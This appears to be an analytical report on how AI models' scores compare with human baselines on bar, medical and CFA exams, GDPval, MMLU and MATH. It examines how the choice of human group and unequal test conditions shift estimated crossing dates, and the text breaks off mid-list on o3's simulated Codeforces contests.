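*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reports Uniform Bar Exam scores of 213 for ChatGPT and 297 for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 213 and 298, and puts the two models at about the 10th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so its models went from clearly failing the exam to passing it everywhere it is used in under four months.

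### Martínez's re-analysis

OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4 on the bar exam is probably much too high. OpenAI's report gives no source for it, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. Eric Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* traced the figure to a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score well below first-time candidates. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) gives recent Illinois pass rates of 43% for February and 68% for July.

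Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile for three other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows, he estimated the distribution of scores by assuming a bell curve around the published first-timers' average of 287.6 points and working out its spread from the pass rate in New York. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to represent people who qualify as lawyers. He puts GPT-4's overall percentile in this group at the 48th in his abstract but at the 45th in his results section, and the 45th fits his other numbers. If 298 points is the 62nd percentile of first-timers, the standard deviation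 is about 34 points and 30% of them score below 270. Out of every 100 first-timers, 70 would therefore pass, and GPT-4 would outscore 32 of those 70, or about 46%.

The correction looks smaller in points. On the same curve, the median first-timer who passed scored about 301, only three points more than GPT-4. But a score at the 90th percentile of first-timers, the level the headline suggested, would be about 331, which is 33 points more than GPT-4 scored.

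The essay scores are the weakest part of the evidence. Two members of Katz's team, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates. Martínez objects that they had no official scoring guide or training as bar examiners, and did not initially grade blind. The graders gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 and converted this proportionally to 140 out of 200 points. Official examiners scale essay marks to match the distribution of multiple-choice scores, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Martínez calculates that a score nine points lower would put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on this part of the exam, down from the 42nd.

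Even so, GPT-4 almost certainly passed. Its total was 28 points above the most common pass mark, so it would have failed only if the graders had overrated its written work by a quarter. Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly its original result.

The wording of the prompt affected GPT-4's percentile more than whether it was compared with February or July candidates. When Martínez simply asked the model to answer each question, it got 70.9% right, placing it at the 48th percentile of people who passed. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5% right, placing it at the 82nd.

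Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had discarded some high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection that February candidates are unusually weak. They agreed with Martínez that the lack of official score distributions makes it difficult to convert scores to percentiles.

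The re-analysis also lowers GPT-3.5's starting point to about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, so the gain to GPT-4 is still 60 percentile points. But among people who qualify, GPT-4 scored near the middle overall and well below the middle on written work, which Martínez considers closer to what lawyers do. He adds that candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, since a higher score has no added benefit. Even a true 90th percentile would therefore be weaker evidence of ability than it would on a test where high scores win places at selective universities.

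### Medical licensing questions

Models reached a passing score in medicine at about the same time. The usual benchmark is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Researchers treat about 60% as a pass. GPT-3.5 scored about 54% on the four-option version in tests by Microsoft researchers. Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted for medicine, scored 67.2% in December 2022. GPT-4, which had no special medical training, scored about 81% in March 2023, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May.

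A commonly quoted score for medical experts is 87%. Med-PaLM 2 fell just short of it, and GPT-4 passed it in November 2023, when Microsoft researchers used an elaborate prompting method to raise its score to 90.2%. That was 11 months after Med-PaLM reached the pass mark. OpenAI's o1-preview later scored about 96%, though GPT-4's result had left only 9.8 points to gain.

Models had crossed the human expert range on both the bar and medical exams before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Training on large amounts of text was enough to pass these exams, which test broad knowledge, although the best medical score also relied on extra computation per question.

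### Chartered Financial Analyst exams

Models took longer on finance exams. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three levels, each with its own exam. Level I has separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions about case studies, and Level III adds written answers. *THaLLE* (2024), a technical report on a financial language model, gives an average Level I pass rate of 41% over ten years.

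The CFA Institute does not publish its pass marks, so Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023) estimated them in *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, partly from scores that candidates had reported on Reddit. They judged that GPT-4 would pass Level I. At Level II, the result was unclear when the model answered directly, but it passed when it reasoned step by step or saw worked examples first.

*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested older and newer models on the same 980 practice questions. The table gives their scores with step-by-step reasoning. The Level III score is the average of the multiple-choice and written parts.

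| Model | Version tested | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated pass mark | – | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | January 2024 | 64% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 81% | 70% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 91% | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 96% | 93% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 97% | 93% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

GPT-4 failed Level III by one percentage point. GPT-4o passed, though it was not a reasoning model. It had failed this level in a 2024 study by Mahfouz and colleagues, scoring 46.2% on the written part, compared with 66.7% in the newer test by Patel and colleagues. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the practice exams and a newer version of the model. Their automatic grader, o4-mini, may also have marked too high, since AI graders tend to favour long answers. When GPT-4o answered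 without reasoning first, it averaged 63.2%, barely a pass.

The first clear pass was by a reasoning model, o1, which scored 79.09% on Level III practice questions in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025). On that study's Level II questions, o1 scored 89.32% and GPT-4o scored 59.55%, which is 14 points below GPT-4o's score in Patel and colleagues' test. Practice exams evidently differ enough to change whether a borderline model passes, but this matters less for stronger models. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI each graded the written answers, and many leading models passed Level III by either set of grades.

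Models took 17 months, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, to get from a Level I pass to a Level III pass if GPT-4o's result stands. If o1 was the first to pass Level III, they took 21 months, counting to its release in December 2024. These times do not show how long models took to get from the level of a new analyst to that of a leading one, because nobody has published scores for those groups on the same questions.

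A model can also pass and still do badly on some topics. GPT-5 answered every Level I question on quantitative methods correctly, but got 9 of the 12 Level III questions on performance measurement wrong. Ethics was a persistent weakness. On Level II, the strongest models missed 17% to 21% of the ethics questions, and two others missed 46%. The questions were behind a paywall, but Patel and colleagues could not rule out that the training data included discussions of them.

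The table below gives the first model to reach each pass mark.

| Exam | First model to pass | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Med-PaLM | December 2022 |
| Bar exam | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| CFA Level I | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| CFA Level II | GPT-4, with step-by-step reasoning | March 2023 |
| CFA Level III | GPT-4o or o1 | August or December 2024 |

Reasoning models arrived midway through the period in which AI models could first have passed Level III, so they may not have been necessary for a pass. But they clearly raised scores, especially on case studies and written answers.

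### Graded professional work

In September 2025, OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark meant to come closer than exams to the work people do in their jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document, and takes a professional about seven hours on average.

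Other professionals in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work as better or equally good. On a public subset of 220 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. GPT-4o scored 12.5%, although it had passed the CFA practice exams.

Models reached parity with experts within months. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons with experts in December 2025, up from 38.8% for GPT-5 in August. Ties account for more than half of this increase, rising from about 3% of comparisons to 21%, while outright wins rose from 35.5% to 49.8%. When graders had to choose a winner, the model's share rose from 37.1% for GPT-5 to 61.0% for GPT-5.2. This is a better measure of parity because a model exactly as good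 as the experts would score 50%, whereas counting ties along with wins would raise its score above 50%. GPT-5.2 was ahead of the experts by either measure. A 2026 conference poster by the *GDPval* team reported that the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons.

These results do not give a crossing time, because OpenAI never tested beginners, but they show that parity came later on this kind of work than on the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed 33 months before GPT-5.2 appeared.

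Part of the delay arises because the bar exam compares a model with people trying to enter a profession, while GDPval compares it with people who have done the job for years. The tasks also differ. Each multiple-choice question on the bar exam has one correct answer, and candidates have an average of 1 minute 48 seconds to choose it. Much of what candidates have to memorise is in a model's training data, which is why Martínez says GPT-4 could in effect take a closed-book exam with the book open.

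In GDPval, a model has to keep track of several files and instructions and produce a finished document, so one mistake can spoil otherwise good work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks that take people under two hours, and steadily worse on longer ones. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares until the researchers told it to check how its pages looked. This instruction and other changes to the prompt raised its win rate by five percentage points, so some of the gap between GPT-5 and the experts had little to do with professional knowledge.

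### Whether parity on GDPval means parity at work

A model that matches experts on GDPval may still save them much less time than its score implies. Experts averaged 404 minutes per task in the public subset, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If they review one attempt and do the task themselves whenever it is worse than an expert's, the expected time is 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404 minutes, where *w* is the share of attempts at least as good as an expert's. This ignores the few minutes the model needs. For GPT-5, *w* is 39%, so the total is about 355 minutes, a saving of 12%. For GPT-5.2, *w* is 70.9%, and the total falls to about 227 minutes, a saving of 44%. The calculation treats every losing attempt as useless, although graders called many of GPT-5's acceptable. It also leaves out the harm from serious errors that the reviewer misses. Graders described about 3% of GPT-5's losing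 attempts as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

The judgements are also uncertain. Two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time. When new graders looked at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in 23% of cases.

A more basic limitation is that somebody has done part of the job before a GDPval task begins. The prompt explains what to produce and supplies the necessary files, and the model never has to ask a colleague a question, use the firm's own software or decide which problem needs attention. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tested its effect by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

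Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks because these are easy to score, and that real jobs are messier. Models had reached parity on GDPval by then, but AI's economic effects remained muted, and agents still failed at tasks from the author's own job. The article also argues that automating some tasks shifts the bottleneck to others. If AI writes better interview questions than a podcast host, for example, the host's contribution becomes asking good follow-ups during the conversation. A list of someone's current tasks may therefore leave out the ones that will keep them employed.

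The muted economic effects are the weaker part of this case. As Patwardhan and colleagues note, electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after they worked, so slow adoption could hide models that are already capable. Slow adoption is a harder way to explain the results on less tidy work. In January 2026, Rothman, Burstein and colleagues tested eight AI agents on long tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers that required navigating realistic collections of files and software. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks on a single attempt. GPT-5.2, which had just overtaken the experts on GDPval, came second.

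## How the choice of human baseline changes the crossing time

A crossing time depends on two human scores as much as on the models' scores. Researchers use "human level" for the results of people ranging from anonymous online workers to olympiad medallists, and some of these results come from a single person. On MMLU and MATH, two of the best-known tests, reasonable changes to the human scores or the test conditions move the crossing time by a year or more.

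### The groups behind "human level"

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab sorts published human scores into these groups:

| Group | Who belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | Online crowd workers or other non-specialists | 34.5% on MMLU |
| Skilled generalists | Highly educated people from outside the field | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond |
| Domain experts | PhD-level specialists or professionals in the field | 81.2% on GPQA Diamond |
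| Expert committees | Several experts with pooled results | 35% on FrontierMath |
| Top performers | Elite competitors, the top 5% of test-takers or the best score on record | 90% on GeoBench, a geography test that uses images |

The "average people" are rarely a random sample of the population. For example, the crowd workers who scored 88.4% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, all had at least a high-school education and had passed a qualifying round. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes similar screening behind the human scores on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. In one case, people had to answer at least 65% of the trial questions correctly to take part.

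Some human scores are majority votes, which are usually higher than a typical voter's score. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A model that scores 90% would beat each person but lose to the group. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the average crowd worker scored 77% and a panel scored 98%.

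The scores for expert committees don't all measure the same thing. The 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that at least one of several teams solved. The teams' 40 members were a mix of outstanding mathematics undergraduates and specialists, and they worked for four and a half hours with internet access. Each team may have scored well below 35%. For PRBench Finance, a test of professional finance tasks, the lab uses 79.6%, which is how often experts agreed with each other. A committee that took the test might score higher or lower.

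### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives two human scores for MMLU, a test of 57 subjects. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, less than ten points above chance. The higher score, 89.8%, is an estimate of expert performance. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams, so the team used the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile on those exams, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where the team had no such data, it made an educated guess. The estimate therefore describes a hypothetical person who is in the top 5% in every subject, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

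The paper doesn't show when models first passed the crowd workers, because two had already done so when it came out in September 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained to answer questions, scored 48.9%. The crossing probably began only a few months earlier, because a version of the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that meaningful progress on the test had only recently become possible.

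The crossing appeared to end in December 2023, when Google's *Introducing Gemini* called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, gives its score as 90.04%, which is 0.24 percentage points above the estimate for experts, or about 34 of the 14,079 test questions. The score depended on a procedure in which Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought for each question and gave the most common answer if enough of them agreed. If they didn't, it gave a single answer without reasoning first. In the usual setting, with five worked examples and one answer per question, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%.

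If we count only single attempts, OpenAI's models passed the 89.8% estimate in September 2024. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-4o and 92.3% for o1-preview. Another developer's model may have passed the estimate earlier.

The end date could arguably be earlier, too. The 89.8% estimate is based on real exams, but about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Someone who answered 89.8% of the sound questions correctly and lost a mark on every faulty one would score about 84%. GPT-4 passed that score in March 2023.

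| Upper baseline and conditions | Model | Date | Minimum crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84%, allowing for faulty questions | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 30 months |
| 89.8%, with 32 samples per question | Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 39 months |
| 89.8%, single attempt, OpenAI's models only | o1-preview | September 2024 | 48 months |

All three crossing times are measured from the paper's publication, so the true times are probably a few months longer. The longest is 18 months longer than the shortest, although all three use the same estimate of expert performance.

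### MATH

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Models have to produce the answer, so guessing gains them almost nothing. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave six university students one hour to solve 20 randomly chosen problems, calculating by hand (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021).

A PhD student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics scored lowest, with 8 out of 20 (40%). A student with mixed feelings about the subject solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. Two students shared the top score of 18 (90%). One had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the other had reached the US olympiad several times. The gold medallist lost marks only through small arithmetic errors, and the researchers note that an expert with enough time should in theory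 score 100%.

The 40% and 90% that people often cite as the human range on MATH are each one person's score on 20 problems. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the PhD student's score on the full test runs from about 22% to 61%, and the interval for the medallist's score runs from about 70% to 97%.

In 2021, the best model scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. GPT-3, one of the largest models at the time, had about 10^11. They concluded that progress would require new algorithms. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva passed 40%. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues had trained it further on technical text (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). According to *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026),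 Minerva solved about half the problems, and the gains came largely from writing out its reasoning and choosing among several sampled answers.

OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on MATH in a single attempt in September 2024. The crossing took 27 months from Minerva in June 2022 to o1's announcement, or 30 months to its release that December. MMLU took longer, partly because its human scores are further apart. After correcting for guessing, the gap between them is about 3.8 units of log-odds on MMLU and 2.6 on MATH.

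The 27-month crossing starts with a model that could choose among several answers and ends with one that had a single attempt. If we require a single attempt at both ends, the crossing may have started as late as GPT-4's release in March 2023, which would shorten it to 18 months. In Google's comparison of models from 2023, only GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, at about 53% each, scored above the PhD student's 40% on MATH. The other models with a listed score, including GPT-3.5, scored below the student.

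The starting date is also sensitive to errors in the lower baseline, but only if the true baseline is higher. If the PhD student's true score were 22%, Minerva would still be the first model to pass it, because earlier models had scored only about 7%. If it were 61%, GPT-4o would have fallen just short, with 60.3% in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's models would then have crossed the whole range in at most four months, between GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and the announcement of o1. The result is the same if we replace the PhD student with the next-lowest scorer, who got 65%.

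The end date depends less on the choice of baseline. By OpenAI's figures, any upper baseline from 61% to 94% puts the end date in September 2024, because o1-preview and o1 jumped over most of that range together.

### What benchmark reports leave out

In a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used to evaluate AI models. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, they argue that existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough for firm comparisons between people and AI. Wei and colleagues recommend a checklist for collecting and reporting human scores.

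*HumanVQA* (2026), a later audit, examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks in a toolkit for testing models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and two of those gave no numerical score. Just one stated how long participants had to answer. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a low human score reflects hard questions or too little time.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that reports give the number of participants in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Reports should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and give another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

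The MATH paper documents its human baselines in more detail than most reports do. It gives the participants' backgrounds, the time limit, the rule against calculators and the number of people, which lets readers see that the baselines are weak because so few took part.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most human groups have taken only a few tests, and different groups have usually taken different ones, so comparing the groups requires a way to relate scores across tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for AI models, building on the S-shaped curves that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores.

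The index links benchmarks through the models they have in common. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, the scores give an indirect comparison of A with C through B. The statistical model does this with all the available scores at once.

The scores alone don't determine the index's zero point or the size of its unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like a chess rating, the index has no maximum, and a value is meaningful only in comparison with others. A ten-point gain should represent the same increase in ability anywhere on the scale. The current version also gives each model a range of plausible values.

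Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. If two human groups scored 20% and 80% on both benchmarks, models improving at a steady rate would take nearly three times as long to cross the range on WeirdML. Placing the human groups on the ECI scale would show whether their abilities really were further apart on WeirdML.

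Some of the scores in the index come from the developers, who may publish only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, and it requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are.

### Adding people to a single scale

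In its first analysis, early in 2026, the Policy Lab added human groups to the scale by treating each one as another AI model. It used the units of Ho and colleagues' original paper, in which the best models improve by about half a unit a year. It fitted a straight line to the abilities of the top three models over time and read off when the line reached each group's ability.

| Group | Estimated ability | Crossing date |
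|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Expert committees | 2.97 | – |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

On these figures, models took 29 months to get from the level of average people to that of domain experts, and will take another 29 to reach that of top performers. The gap in ability is 1.99 units for each stage. If this is right, top performers are as far above domain experts as domain experts are above average people, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow human range.

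However, the estimates for most groups are based on two to four scores each. The estimate for top performers uses just two, the olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH and the best player's 90% on GeoBench. Since o1 had passed 90% on MATH in 2024, this group's high position probably comes mostly from GeoBench. The projected date for AI to match the best people on technical and scientific tests may therefore depend largely on one person's score in a geography game. The lab's 95% confidence interval for that date, May 2027 to March 2028, doesn't include uncertainty about how good top performers are.

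The six students had worked on problems of all levels, but the lab used their MATH scores, including the medallist's, as baselines for Level 5, which contains only the hardest problems. The PhD student would probably have scored below 40% on Level 5 alone.

The date for average people is no more certain. GPT-3 had beaten crowd workers on MMLU by 2020, more than two years before the lab's date of December 2022. The lab's estimate is later because it also includes the 88.4% that screened crowd workers scored on ScienceQA.

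The lab had left out eight benchmarks because they were easy for people but hard for AI. When it added them back, average people scored higher than both skilled generalists and domain experts, because the index bases difficulty on how much AI models struggle. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which were rated as hard, and had done very well on them, while skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests and had done badly.

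The lab then filled in some of the missing scores by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. This moved most expert groups back above average people, so missing data explained at least part of the strange order. But the lab thought the average group was still too high.

One reader objected that models clearly had not overtaken average people or experts, because both were still employable. The lab replied that it was comparing only accuracy on closed-ended technical questions.

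### Four abilities instead of one

The lab's second analysis, from September 2026, rates every model and human group on four abilities, because a single rating can't describe a model that beats people at science but loses to them at puzzles. Suppose a person has a puzzle ability of 2 and a science ability of 0, while a model has the reverse. On a puzzle test where someone with an ability of 1 would score 50%, the person would score about 73% and the model about 27%. On an equally hard science test, the scores would be swapped.

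The method has four steps:

1. Each test-taker, whether a model or a human group, gets four ability values, *θ*₁ to *θ*₄.
2. Each benchmark gets four weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄, for how much it draws on each ability, and a difficulty, *d*. The weights can't be negative, so more ability never lowers a score.
3. The method multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results and subtracts the difficulty. The S-shaped curve σ turns this total into an expected score of *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*), where *c* is the score from random guessing.
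4. Actual scores vary around the expected score, by more on some benchmarks than on others. A computer searches for combinations of abilities, weights and difficulties that fit the actual scores, and keeps a range of plausible values for each.

The method adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

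The lab named the four abilities only after the computer had identified them, by looking at which benchmarks depended most heavily on each. It called them fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer) and legacy question answering (older, mostly saturated tests).

The main difficulty is a lack of data. In a table with a row for every test-taker and a column for every benchmark, only 6% of the cells would contain a score. The average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many sets of abilities fit such sparse data equally well, so repeated runs of the calculation produced two different ones.

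The lab added two assumptions to narrow the possibilities. The first requires domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at all four abilities, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. The lab did not assume any order between top performers and expert committees. The second assumption is that each new model in a family, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus line, is probably better than the one before, especially after a long gap. Clear evidence from the scores can override this second assumption.

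With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities. The method also predicted scores the lab had held back better than before, and much better than the one-scale version did. But ordering the human groups did not improve the predictions by itself, and the gain came only when the lab added the assumption about model families. The data therefore give little evidence on whether the human ordering is correct.

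### Different dates for passing the experts

Most of the runs gave these results for the best models in late August 2026:

| Ability | Position of the best models | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Above every human group | – |
| Abstract puzzles | About level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Agentic tasks | Just reaching skilled generalists | Expert committees by mid-2027 |
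| Older question-answering tests | Below people | None, because nobody had tested recent models |

In the lab's second analysis, every model released since 2023 scored above every human group in science. The first analysis, which also used mainly technical and scientific tests, put the crossing of domain experts in May 2025. The two methods therefore date the crossing at least 17 months apart, and possibly more than two years apart. If "expert level" means solving abstract puzzles, the second analysis puts the crossing in 2027, two years later than the first did.

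Despite the earlier date for science, models from 2023 did not beat experts on every science test. GPT-4 scored 35.7% on GPQA Diamond, far below either group of experts. The second analysis combines GPQA with other tests on which experts did much worse. On WMDP Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, people with PhDs in the field scored 43.3%, while the best model scored 80.9%. The lab thinks such results mainly show that models can recall facts from across a field, which is a small part of doing science.

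The comparison on puzzles is weak for a different reason, because the lab's data include no scores for domain experts on abstract puzzle tests. The experts rank high largely because they are assumed to be at least as good as skilled generalists, a group that includes science and engineering graduates who scored 98% on ARC-AGI. That assumption may well be true, but nobody has tested it.

The lab also classified some of the same human scores differently in its two analyses. It counted the medallist's 90% on MATH as a top performer's score in the first analysis and as a domain expert's in the second. It changed the label on the 89.8% estimate for MMLU from domain expert to "high school top performer", although the test includes questions from professional law and medicine. These changes could shift the crossing dates without any new test results.

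Four of the ten runs also placed the human groups differently from the other six, although they found the same four abilities and fitted the scores equally well. These four runs placed the human groups an average of 2.71 units lower on agentic tasks, 1.58 higher on older question-answering tests and 0.71 higher on puzzles, but in almost the same place on science. They also shifted 18 older or smaller models on the agentic scale.

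Two such different answers can fit the data equally well because a score depends only on the weighted total of the four abilities. If a group's agentic ability goes down and another ability goes up, its expected scores may hardly change. People have taken very few agentic tests, so there is little data to rule out either answer. If the four runs are right, the best models will soon pass every human group on agentic tasks but still do worse than average people on puzzles. A run's answer can depend on where it starts, so the six-to-four split doesn't give the odds that either answer is right.

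More data from AI models alone would not fix this. The lab's main request is for researchers to give easy and medium tests to experts and hard tests to average people, so that the groups have more tests in common.

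## Unequal conditions in comparisons of models and humans

Models and people have often taken the same test under different conditions. A model may get a thousand attempts where a person gets one, or a person may have to work without the reference sources they use every day. These differences can shift the date of a crossing by months, even if the human scores are sound.

### Performance and competence

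Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. For example, fluent speakers know the grammar of their language but still stumble over long, convoluted sentences because they run out of working memory.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this idea to AI. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. They drop things because of poor motor control. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language instead, and it still failed to learn the grammar.

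Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if superficial obstacles like these don't decide the result. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or give each a version of the task that suits them. For example, some image-recognition networks give patterns of visual noise seemingly absurd labels such as "crossword puzzle", but people who have to choose from a few of a network's labels agree with it more often than chance would predict. Identical conditions are not always fair. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water and children stickers, because the same reward would not motivate both.

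Comparisons can be biased in either direction. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, found that recent models could match or beat people under conditions that suited machines, but struggled with some everyday categories without extra training or a tailored set-up. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of the opposite mistake of judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do.

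Conditions can differ in at least seven ways:

- **Attempts:** how many answers each side can produce or submit.
- **Selection:** how the best answer is chosen, and whether this requires knowing which answers are correct.
- **Time:** how long each side has.
- **Tools:** whether each side can search the web, run code or ask colleagues.
- **Cost:** how much each side can spend.
- **Motivation:** whether the people have a reason to try hard.
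- **Prior exposure:** whether either side has seen the questions before.

### Attempts and selection

The AIME is a 15-question exam for strong mathematics students at American high schools. OpenAI reported three scores for o1 on the 2024 exams:

| Procedure | Score | Correct answers out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 74% | 11.1 |
| Most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% | 12.5 |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a scoring model | 93% | 13.9 |

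OpenAI's announcement says in its first sentence that o1 ranks among the top 500 students in the country. That ranking is based on the score of 13.9, for which o1 had a thousand attempts at each question, whereas students give one answer.

Repeated attempts helped less than switching to a better model. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1-preview's score from 45% to 57%, still well below o1's score on a single attempt. It raised GPT-4o's score only from 9% to 13%. This method can't help on a question where the model's most common answer is wrong, so it helps little with a model that usually fails.

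Neither voting nor the scoring model used the answer key. Repeated attempts help much more when a reliable check can identify a correct one. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 64 give 96%.

In programming contests, a computer checks each submission. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi, a specialised version of OpenAI's o1, had the same limits as the students, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote thousands of programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs and submitted some from the most promising groups.

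| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random selection | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, chosen by its selection method | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

o1-ioi reached the gold-medal threshold of about 360 only when the submission limit was relaxed. A student would have to submit a program every 0.6 seconds to make 10,000 submissions on each of the six problems in ten hours. The score of 362 therefore shows that o1-ioi's submissions included good programs, but not that it could identify them.

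OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems after the contest. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system competed in the online track under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. It finished ahead of all but five of the 330 humans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

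### How OpenAI simulated contests for o3

The Codeforces rating of 2724 that OpenAI gave o3 also depended on repeated attempts. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes the method:

1. OpenAI chose 12 contests held between December 2023 and August 2024, after o3's training data ended.
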